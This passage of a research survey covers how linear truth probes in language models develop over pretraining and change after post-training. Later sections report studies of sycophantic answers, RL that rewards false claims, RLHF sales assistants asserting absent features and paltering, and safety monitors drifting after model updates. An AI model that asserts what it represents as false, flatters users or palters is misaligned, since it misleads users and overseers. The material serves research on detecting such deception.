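A subject adds its correct attribute to the vector and subtracts itself, while an attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. For "France Paris", the two contributions are u(Paris) − e(France) and e(France) − u(Paris), which cancel exactly. For "France Rome", they are u(Paris) − e(France) and e(Italy) − u(Rome), and nothing cancels. The vector is therefore shorter after a true pair than after a false one.

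The rescaling step, known as layer normalization and standard in transformers, turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. Suppose the next subject is Spain. After "France Paris", the only attribute left in the vector is Madrid, and dividing by the short length gives it a score of 0.45, while every other attribute scores 0. After "France Rome", the attributes left over from the first pair make the vector longer, so Madrid's score drops to 0.33, and Paris, one of those attributes, gets the same score. Multiplying the scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities magnifies the contrast, so the model gives Madrid a high probability after a true pair and spreads the probability more widely after a false one.

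Normalization also makes truth readable by a linear probe, which is impossible without it. The true pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" use the same four tokens as the false pairs "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Before normalization, the two sets of vectors therefore have the same sum, and so do their scores from any linear probe. This means no linear probe can score both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it. Normalization divides the vectors of true texts by a smaller length, so any component that was the same size in every text, such as the marker for a token's position, becomes larger in true texts. A linear probe can then separate true texts from false ones by reading that component.

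A fuller version, which learned all its weights from texts with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, learned the facts before it developed a truth signal. Within 1,000 training batches it predicted the right attribute in over 99% of true texts, but its predictions were just as confident in false ones. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the right attribute after a false pair. The signal appeared later when only one text in a thousand was false, and never appeared when all the texts were true. However, the simplest version, whose attention is fixed, develops the signal even from true texts alone.

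### From the toy model to real ones

The researchers then trained small transformers, with up to nine layers, on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. These models also memorised facts first and separated true from false later. But each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show that one truth direction would work for many types.

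Llama-3-8B, which Meta pretrained on ordinary text, behaves as the hypothesis predicts. The probability of the right answer in a statement about which language someone speaks was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe also separated true from false statements of this type with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers.

To study pretraining itself, the researchers tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open base model. Each prompt contained four factual statements, and those before the last were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model's most likely token completed the last statement correctly, how well a probe distinguished true contexts from false ones, and how much more uncertain the model was after a false context, measured as extra entropy.

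| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC | Extra entropy after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.802 | 0.421 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The three columns rise together, so Pythia doesn't switch cleanly from memorising to separating. The researchers suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. The untrained model's AUROC is 0.383, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that the test is noisy and that small differences between checkpoints mean little.

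They found no evidence that layer normalization creates the separation in Pythia-6.9B, where truth becomes gradually more readable over many layers. The toy model therefore explains why next-token prediction can reward a truth signal, but large models probably compute theirs differently. The toy circuit also cannot handle "not". It would match Paris with France in "Paris is not in France" and treat the sentence as true, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes on larger models could handle negations.

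The circuit compares the attribute in a statement with the one most often given for that subject in the training text. If Sydney had been given as the capital of Australia in most of that text, "Sydney" would cancel and "Canberra" would leave a residue.

### Probe error over pretraining

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained probes on 360 pretraining checkpoints of a 7B model from the LLM360 project, using answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, which suggested that the truth signal was complete long before training ended. But a probe trained on so few examples can stop improving while the signal is still getting clearer. They also split the answers at random, so answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test sets.

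The results changed with more data. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built over a million statements from Wikidata5M, a database of facts about entities. The statements come in minimal pairs, which differ only in the words that make one true and the other false. One pair says that the entertainer Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) and in the United States Marine Corps (false). Each wrong answer is the right answer for some other subject in the same relation, so a probe gains little from learning which answers tend to be true.

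The pairs cover 37 relations, such as birthplaces and political parties, and no relation appears in both the training and test sets. The probe therefore has to find something that different kinds of true statements share, which the single-relation experiments above did not require. Some spelling cues remain, since a classifier that uses only the statement's text reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on given names, one of the test relations.

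Wu and Wei fitted a new linear probe at each of several checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model family, using a million labels and the hidden state at the last token. The table gives the probe error (1 minus AUROC).

| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | – |
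| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

On this test, the signal keeps improving long after the early steps. Training after stage 1 removed about another quarter of the 7B model's error and 30% of the 32B model's. Post-training lowered the error a little further. Because the researchers refitted the probe each time, the figures do not show whether the truth direction stayed the same.

They also do not show why the error fell. A model that has not stored where Bruce Darnell served cannot separate the two statements, however clearly it represents truth in general. Wu and Wei sampled subjects across all levels of fame, so many of the facts are obscure. Some of the improvement probably came from the model learning more facts. Pythia also learned more facts over the same kind of training, as its completions showed.

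### Model size

The same ambiguity affects the relation between probe error and model size. For the seven base models of the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Wu and Wei used a larger probe that reads every layer at every token. Its error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest, close to the power law

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model multiplies the error by 0.86. In the four other families they tested, the factor ranged from 0.76 for Qwen3.5 to 0.93 for Ministral-3, so scale helps everywhere but by very different amounts. Since the OLMo-3 checkpoints had the simpler last-token probe, their errors are not directly comparable with these.

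E(N) is the error with plenty of labels. With D labels, the law for the larger probe becomes

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the error is 0.5, the same as guessing, and it approaches E(N) as the number of labels grows. For Qwen2.5, B is 3,400. The fit is typically off by 0.03, which is worse than the fit for size alone, but the trend is large. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best error, and the largest needed about 240.

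A small labelled dataset therefore exaggerates the advantage of a large model, because the small model's probe would still improve a lot with more labels. Too few labels can also make a signal look much weaker than it is. For the released OLMo-3 7B base model, the last-token probe has an error of 0.21 with 1,000 labels and 0.111 with a million. Two studies of the same checkpoint could therefore report errors that differ by almost a factor of two just because they used different numbers of labels.

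In Qwen2.5, as in Pythia, the truth signal builds over many layers. Last-token probes on the first layer did little better than guessing. The best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network at every model size. The last layer, whose hidden state directly produces the next token, was always worse than the best one, by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest.

### Does the output keep pace?

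Wu and Wei measured only hidden states, so their laws describe how readable truth is there but don't cover how far the output falls behind. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured both hidden states and outputs over pretraining, but for a different kind of fact. In their test, described earlier, the model must identify which randomly assigned task the prompt gave to one of six named entities. This shows whether a model can keep track of what it has just read, not whether it has learned anything about the world. The probe also has to identify the right task rather than judge a statement true or false.

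Across all public checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's own accuracy rose to 0.610. Picking one of the six tasks at random would give 0.167. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's grew by 0.179 for every tenfold increase in training (95% interval from 0.126 to 0.279).

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran a prespecified test of whether the output lagged behind the hidden states in reaching the answer, and found no delay. The estimated lag was 0.061 of a tenfold step, with an interval that includes zero. The probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint, so the test could not show when the answer first became decodable. The evidence supports a widening gap between the hidden states and the output, but not a fixed order in which they reached the answer.

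The kind of error changed too. In a separate set of 400 trials per checkpoint, errors fell only from 330 to 272, but those in which the probe identified the right task rose from 75 to 225, or from 23% to 83% of errors. By the end of training, steering towards the decoded task also corrected far more of the errors.

These counts do not prove that the output stage lost information, because the logits can still carry it when the top choice is wrong. The logits of the wrong answers also moved towards the right one, which counting only top choices misses. In the trials for the decoder comparison, the correct task trailed the top choice by a median of 2.9 at an early checkpoint and 1.6 at the last one. Even so, the correct task came second in only 43 of the 193 late errors, so most of these errors were not near misses.

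The result also depends on the model and the probe. In Pythia-410M, the gap did not grow significantly because the probe barely learned to read the right task. In another series of runs, which always used the middle layer, probes for models of 1B parameters and above ended at 0.65 to 0.71, well below 0.972. Because 0.972 and 0.610 come from one model with a well-chosen layer, the gap between them shouldn't be treated as typical of base models.

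### Recognising facts before producing them

For facts stored in a model's weights, the closest evidence on timing is behavioural. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared how well models generate a fact with how well they verify it. They invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They then fine-tuned eight models from four families on the paraphrases alone. At intervals, they asked each model to name the cure (generation) and to judge whether a proposed cure was correct (verification).

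During this acquisition phase, every model learned to verify answers before it learned to generate them. For a while, a model could judge whether a proposed cure was correct well above chance, but it almost never named the right one itself. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini. It was not visible in the training loss, which fell smoothly the whole time.

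Part of the explanation is that verification is easier. To answer a yes-or-no question, the model needs only an association strong enough to favour one answer over the other, while generation requires it to produce an invented name token by token. Guessing also gives 50% accuracy on balanced yes-or-no questions and almost zero on open ones, so the gap between the two accuracy curves overstates the difference in what the model has learned. The model still learned verification first, since its accuracy on each task is compared with chance for that task, and verification rose above chance earlier.

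The toy model showed the opposite order, producing the right attribute long before it could tell true pairs from false. This may be because it had to learn how to check a statement, whereas the models of Davidson and colleagues could already do this and only needed the new facts. If so, the truth signal as a whole may form later in pretraining than the first facts, and the model may recognise each later fact before it can recall it.

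In the continual learning phase, the researchers trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Generation of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models, so forgetting reopened the gap between the two. Similarly, a model might still be able to verify a fact that appeared early in pretraining and rarely again, but no longer generate it.

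The updating phase replaced the answer in every paraphrase, for example by naming a different drug as the cure. The models then generated the new answer instead of the old one, but still classified both as correct. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The new text never included a statement that the old answer was wrong, and real text often omits this too. After such an update, the generated answer is more current than the verification judgement, contrary to the usual assumption that verification is the better guide to what is true.

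The models in this study had already gone through instruction tuning when the researchers added the facts, so nobody has yet tested these dynamics at the scale of pretraining. The gap may also be hard to find in ordinary base models. Davidson and colleagues note that Song and colleagues (2025) found none for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They attribute this to models encountering such facts often enough to master both abilities.

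A comparison of facts with different amounts of coverage supports this. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could neither recall nor verify the least documented facts, such as old lottery numbers, and could do both for the best documented, such as recent share prices. For facts in between, they were better at verifying than recalling. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Both models are heavily post-trained, so the pattern is only indirect evidence about pretraining.

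### A gap without an aim to be truthful

A base model predicts how a text continues. When the text comes from an unreliable writer, the best prediction may be false, so predicting well can create a gap between the truth signal and the output. In the toy model, which is the extreme case, the attribute after a false pair is random, so an ideal predictor gives every attribute, including the right one, a probability of 1 in 512. The model has memorised the right answer but does not favour it, because it represents the text as false.

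The model uses the truth signal to estimate how reliable the text is, so it would be misleading to call this behaviour a failure to use stored information. It isn't a lie either, because the model makes no assertion of its own. Llama-3-8B's lower confidence after false sentences looks like a mild version of the same behaviour.

The Pythia-1.4B errors are different because the prompt states the assignments plainly and gives no reason to expect a wrong answer. The right task is therefore also the best prediction, and picking another one is an error even under the model's training objective. To tell the two cases apart for stored facts, a researcher could put true statements before the question and see whether the gap shrinks. If it does, the model was probably predicting unreliable text; otherwise, retrieval or the prompt format is the more likely cause.

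A base model can also be wrong when its internal truth signal matches its output. If a misconception dominates the training text, the model will tend to output it, and a truth signal that tracks the majority will tend to mark it as true.

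## What post-training does to the truth signal

A base model can already separate many true statements from false ones, but post-training changes its weights and may change this truth signal. If a probe fitted to the base model fails on a later version but works once refitted to that version, the signal is still present but represented differently.

### Base probes on chat models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes on the base model Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to two models made from it. One was an SFT model trained on Tülu 3, an open collection of instruction data. The other was Meta's Instruct version, which was not built from the SFT model.

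Every prompt gave the model four labelled statements, two true and two false, and then a fifth to judge. Du and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token, where the model is about to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", and used the difference between the mean hidden states for true and false statements as the truth direction. They trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on the sixth. The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, on three of the six test sets.

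| Test statements | Base model, own probe | SFT model, own probe | SFT model, base probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

Across all six sets, the base probe's accuracy was at most 2.3 points below that of the model's own probe. The largest difference was 3.8 points in the base probe's favour, on translations in the Instruct model. On cities, the base probe was right 81.1% of the time on the base model and 95.9% on the Instruct model, so post-training made those statements easier to classify along the base probe's direction.

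The method can detect changes from post-training. Du and colleagues used much the same method to build directions for refusing requests in the base and Instruct models. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction to its hidden states made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

They also copied hidden states from one model into another while the second model judged a statement. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but states from the post-trained models often failed in the base model. Post-training seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones that the base model cannot use.

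The truth result covers only easy cases, though. The statements are short and uncontroversial, and the four examples make the task clear even to a base model. The probe also reads the hidden state just before the verdict, so it may partly detect which word the model is about to write. The experiment shows that base and post-trained models judge simple facts along nearly the same direction, but it provides little evidence about cases where the model's answer is false.

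### Truth becomes easier to read

On the harder test that Wu and Wei built from Wikidata facts, refitted probes had lower error after post-training. With a million labels, error fell from 0.111 in the OLMo-3 7B base model to 0.096 in the final Instruct model. At 32B, it fell from 0.072 in the base model to 0.062 in the Think reasoning model. The gain was already present after SFT, since the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints at each size were within 0.002 of each other.

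The gain was larger when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels, the 7B model's error fell from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16, and the 32B model's fell from 0.15 to between 0.10 and 0.11. Preference tuning with DPO also helped a little with this few labels, reducing the 7B model's error from 0.16 to 0.14, but it made no further difference at 32B.

The Qwen2.5 family shows the same pattern at all seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, the Instruct models' errors were 0.60 to 0.87 times those of the base models. Wu and Wei fitted a law for this probe in which the number of labels needed to get halfway from guessing to the best possible error is B/√N, where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. B was 281 for the base models and 16 for the Instruct models, so the Instruct models needed about one-eighteenth as many labels. The exact ratio is an extrapolation, because the fitted law puts every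 Instruct model's halfway point below 32 labels, the smallest number in the study.

A direction that a probe can find from a few examples is probably prominent. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make truth stand out more among the other things that hidden states encode. New knowledge is a less likely explanation here than for pretraining, because post-training uses far less text and many of these facts are obscure.

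The prompt format may explain some of the gain. Wu and Wei used the same template for base and post-trained models, but it presents each statement as a user's message, which is the format chat models are trained on.

The Qwen3.5 family may be an exception. The post-trained Qwen3.5-27B had an error of 0.036, slightly above the 0.032 that the law fitted to Qwen3.5 base models gives at that size. But individual base models in the family lie up to 0.012 from the fitted curve, so the difference could easily be noise.

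Common belief is a less plausible explanation for these results than for results on most datasets, because hardly anyone has an opinion on questions such as where Bruce Darnell did his military service. To test whether post-training pulls the signal towards what people accept, researchers need a user who has an opinion on the question.

### Sycophantic answers move away from other falsehoods

Ying and colleagues asked a model multiple-choice science questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an invented expert user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, and the option the user thought was right. If the model switched to the user's option, they counted its new answer as a sycophantic lie.

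They paired each lie with a control that had the same question and biography, but in which the user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. To make sure the original answers reflected real beliefs, they kept only questions on which the model had given its answer a probability above 0.5. Results were similar when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched its answer in 8.5% of cases, and did so less often when it had been confident in its original answer or when that answer was correct.

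This design helps separate truth from assertability because the model agrees with the user in both halves of each pair. A probe that tracked only whether the user would accept the answer would score an AUROC of 0.5, while one that tracked what the model had taken to be true would score close to 1.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of ordinary statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical claims and facts about fictional worlds. When they tested these probes on the sycophancy pairs, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and the 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, it was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Post-training therefore moved the results closer to what a probe for assertability would give, although the signal was far from tracking truth cleanly even in the base models.

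To explain the drop, they compared the directions that the different probes use. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which treats every dimension of the hidden state as equally important. But the hidden states in these tests vary along fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192, and differences between probes in the other dimensions hardly affect their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

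sim(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

where a and b are the weight vectors of the two probes.

For example, suppose hidden states have only two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances of 100 and 0.01. Probe a has weights (1, 10) and probe b has weights (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, so they appear nearly opposite. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or +0.98, because the dimension on which they disagree barely varies.

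The weighted similarity predicted how well a probe trained on one kind of statement would work on another, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, where aᵀΣb is the covariance of those scores. If one probe separates the classes well and a second gives closely correlated scores, the second must separate them too.

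By this measure, the directions for sycophancy and for the ordinary kinds of truth are closer together in the base models than in the chat models. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The link is plausible, but the geometry alone can't show that the change causes the behaviour.

The result also depends on how the probe is fitted. In two Qwen2.5 models, the drop appeared only when Ying and colleagues made the penalty on large probe weights 10,000 times stronger. A strong penalty favours directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. Post-training may therefore have changed which directions are prominent in these models, but left a weaker direction that works about as well as it did before.

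The labels also complicate the comparison, because they depend on whether a particular model changed its answer. If researchers test a base model on its chat version's answers, the base model processes lies it did not generate. If they build a separate dataset for each model, the questions differ. In either case, some of the drop from 0.74 could come from the data.

A probe can detect a falsehood even when the assistant agrees with it. Wu and Wei turned their Wikidata facts into conversations in which the user makes a claim and the assistant agrees, and trained probes to detect when the claim was false. In the Qwen2.5 base models of 14B and above, the error fell below 0.05, which none of the seven models achieved on the plain statements. Probes trained on sycophantic examples can therefore work very well, but Ying and colleagues found it difficult to transfer probes from ordinary facts to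 such examples.

### Truth or what the user expects

Ying and colleagues built another dataset to separate truth from the user's expectations. They placed true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects falsehoods, the dataset labels false statements as compliant and true ones as lies.

Unlike ordinary facts, the inverted statements can show whether a probe has learned truth or expectation. A probe trained on ordinary facts that has learned only truth should get nearly every inverted pair the wrong way round, giving an AUROC close to 0, while one that has learned only expectation should have an AUROC close to 1. In the 70B chat model, the AUROC was about 0.55.

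In the reverse test, by contrast, a probe trained on the inverted statements scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts, where a probe for falsehood would score 0 and a probe for expectation would score 1. The trained probe seems to have learned mostly to detect false statements, which were labelled as the right thing to say in its training data.

Neither truth nor expectation explains both results on its own. Probes trained on ordinary facts may pick up a mixture of the two, which would roughly cancel on the inverted statements. Alternatively, the instruction to act dishonestly may disturb the truth signal, which would push both figures towards 0.5 even if the model did not represent the user's expectations. It is also unclear whether post-training made any such mixture worse, because the comparison between base and chat models covers only sycophancy.

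Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, and it did well on each one. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of statement fails to find it. But this direction cannot represent literal truth, because the probe had to favour false statements on the inverted dataset and true ones on the ordinary facts. It can't represent the user's approval either, since that is the same in both halves of each sycophancy pair. It may represent whether the speaker is being honest by the standards of the situation. It may instead be a sum of several narrower directions, each of which matters in only one kind of prompt, a possibility Ying and colleagues consider.

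They did find such narrow directions. They fitted a probe to all the datasets at once, removed its direction from the hidden states, and fitted another to what was left. After they had removed five directions shared by every dataset and nine shared by smaller groups, new probes still worked well on the kind of statement they were trained on, but were near chance on the others. The chat model therefore has no single truth signal that a researcher could track through post-training. A training stage may break the probe for one kind of truth but not the probe for another.

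### The shift at supervised fine-tuning

The probe errors for OLMo-3 dropped at SFT and then hardly changed. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar pattern when they tested whether an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, could recall which task the prompt gave to a named entity. The base model failed on 194 of 400 trials. The SFT version failed on 58, the DPO version on 49 and the final version, after RLVR, on 48.

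Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then levelled off. SFT also improved the model's output and brought the probe's ranking of the candidate tasks closer to the model's own, raising the correlation between them from 0.367 to 0.667.

Subtracting the model's accuracy from the probe's is not a reliable way to measure the gap, because Ravulapalli and Chadha do not state whether the probe's accuracy covers all 400 trials or, as in some of their other tests, only the failures. If it covers only the failures, the figures for the later stages would come from about 50 trials each, and those trials would be different from the 194 that the base model failed. Their release also lacks the code behind the base and final results, so other researchers cannot check how they built those trials.

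Evidence from a different property also suggests that most of the change happens during SFT. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines the direction that indicates whether a model is treating a prompt as a test. In 7B and 32B OLMo models, the directions for the SFT, DPO and Think versions had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with each other. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. The paper interprets this as post-training stabilising a direction that the base model already had.

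Later stages of post-training can leave an internal signal intact even when they change how a model writes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) follows Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through its post-training stages on multi-digit addition, where the model has to keep track of carried digits. Probes recovered the carries about equally well after SFT and after RLVR, though the model's written reasoning became more useful.

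SFT came first in all of these pipelines, so they can't show whether imitating example responses in particular causes the effect. Any first round of training on instructions might have the same effect, leaving little for later rounds to change. A proper comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning requires a model trained with reinforcement learning but without SFT.

### Reinforcement learning

Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code was trained directly from its base model with GRPO, using rewards from coding problems. GRPO samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested checkpoints from this training on their recall task, which was not part of the reward.

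The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint limited the fall to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss, which shows that the frozen probe had become outdated. The remaining loss could mean that the model lost information, or only that the information became harder for a linear probe to read.

In a separate measurement on prompts with ten entities, the model's own recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 training steps, but a probe of its internal signal, tested on held-out trials, showed no trend. The two results conflict on whether code training weakened the signal. With one run and only a few checkpoints, the absence of a trend is weak evidence that nothing was lost. Both results show that not every kind of post-training produces the shift seen at SFT, since this run improved neither the probe nor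 the output.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a signal closer to truth. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether a goal follows from a list of facts and rules. The model earned a reward b for claiming that the goal follows, even without a valid proof. It earned r for answering that the goal doesn't follow, but only if it also correctly listed everything that does.

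On the easier puzzles, the model could produce a correct list 77% of the time before reinforcement learning, so the honest answer earned 0.77r on average. When b was clearly higher than this, the model learned to claim that goals follow when they do not. Bottman and Oblomkov could still recover the truth from its hidden states with a linear probe they had fitted before the training.

Each goal that does not follow from the rules has a twin puzzle in which it does, and the two puzzles differ by only one item in one rule, so a probe has few surface cues to use. The reward also favoured the false answer, so a signal that tracked reward should have flipped with the output. This is good evidence that RLVR can change what a model asserts without erasing its truth signal. However, it comes from one small model, and truth here means following from rules in the prompt, so the result might not hold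 for stored facts.

RLVR may still affect hidden states more broadly. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) estimated how many dimensions a version of Llama-3.1-8B effectively used at each stage. The number fell steadily during RLVR, unlike during SFT and DPO. The study measured overall geometry rather than truth, so a truth direction might remain intact despite this compression.

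### Distillation and outdated probes

Distillation is the other common way to make a reasoning model, and the best evidence on how it affects probes is about harmful requests, not truth. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe prompts from safe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as the safe question "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied the probes unchanged to the developer's instruction-tuned version of each base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1.

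Distillation rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, and instruction tuning rotated it by 17 to 34 degrees. But the AUROC of the base probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On an independent set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Some arithmetic shows why such a large rotation does so little damage. Let d be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in units of their spread. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

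AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the successor's direction has turned by an angle θ and nothing else has changed, a frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation d. For 30 degrees that share is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87.

In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weight vector, and movement in that direction doesn't change the score.

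Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from other labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and they rotated by similar amounts. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the one for harmfulness in all four families. A truth direction would probably rotate about as much, but no one has tested whether a truth probe would survive as well.

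These probes also have a problem that resembles assertability. In the independent set, they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect the appearance of harm. Stable performance after distillation shows that the probes still detect the same property, but it doesn't establish what that property is.

Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because they had barely changed. In a preliminary run, their hidden states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. A frozen probe would almost automatically work on models this similar to their base models. The code-trained OLMo model evidently changed more, since its frozen probe's accuracy fell by 0.15, so the effect of reinforcement learning must depend on the run.

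Lighter training can do more damage than Tsatsos found. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four safety properties on two chat models and then updated the models. Updating with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of the tests. Storing the weights at lower precision did so in only about 2%.

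The difference from Tsatsos's results may come from the choice of layers and properties. Tsatsos picked the best layer for each probe and averaged over the last eight tokens, while Duan read only the last token and included layers from early to late in the network. Results also varied widely by property, with large drops across all updates in 57% of the tests for private information but only 8% of those for refusal. Given this variation, and because truth was not among the four properties, we can't predict from either study how a frozen truth probe would do.

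Most of the loss in probe performance came from drift in the hidden states. When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost performance. The old probes could often be reused too, by mapping the updated model's hidden states back onto the original ones. This mapping required no labels and worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

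## Chat models that assert what they represent as false

Post-training usually leaves the truth signal readable, and often makes it easier to read, but chat models still say false things. Many of these statements are ordinary mistakes, so to show that a model asserts something it represents as false, a researcher needs evidence beyond the statement, either from the hidden states or from other behaviour that relies on the true version.

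### Preference tuning and sales talk

Preference tuning rewards a model for saying what people like to hear. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a simulated online shop, where an assistant helped a user choose among three products. The user asked for a feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the prices. The researchers varied the assistant's private information about the cheapest product, so that the feature was present, absent or unspecified. A second language model classified the assistant's statements to the user across 3,600 scenarios.

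The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction.

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Only the bottom row contains claims that contradict the model's information. When the feature is unspecified, the model has no fact to contradict, so a positive claim is unsupported but isn't a lie. Liang and colleagues call both kinds of claim bullshit, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to truth.

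To measure this indifference, they compare the model's claims with its beliefs. Let p be the model's belief that a statement is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ its average belief in those it claims are false, σ the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. The index is 1 if the two are unrelated. It is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly or, like a consistent liar's, perfectly reverse them. The sign of r distinguishes these two cases.

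Liang and colleagues estimated the "internal belief" in this formula by asking the model about the matter in a multiple-choice question and using the probability of the first token of its reply. The index therefore compares two outputs of the same model and does not measure the gap between its hidden states and its output.

After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% interval from 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The result suggests that the multiple-choice answers kept information that the sales talk left out.

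However, the index can also rise because a model lowers its threshold for making a positive claim, without becoming indifferent to the truth. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, the index is 0.05. If it claims that the first three are true, the index rises to 0.27, even though the model still asserts only the statements it finds most probable. Much of the measured increase could therefore come from a lower threshold, similar to the misplaced threshold that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to every logic question. In the shop data, the tuned model still claimed absent features less often than present ones, so its claims kept some link to the facts.

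RLHF also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, such as by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. In a regression on the users' purchases, the loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's utility scale.

The shop setting probably explains much of the size of these effects, because pleasing the customer and telling the truth often conflict there. In 2,400 scenarios with other assistant roles, paltering and three other kinds of misleading language each increased by less than 10%.

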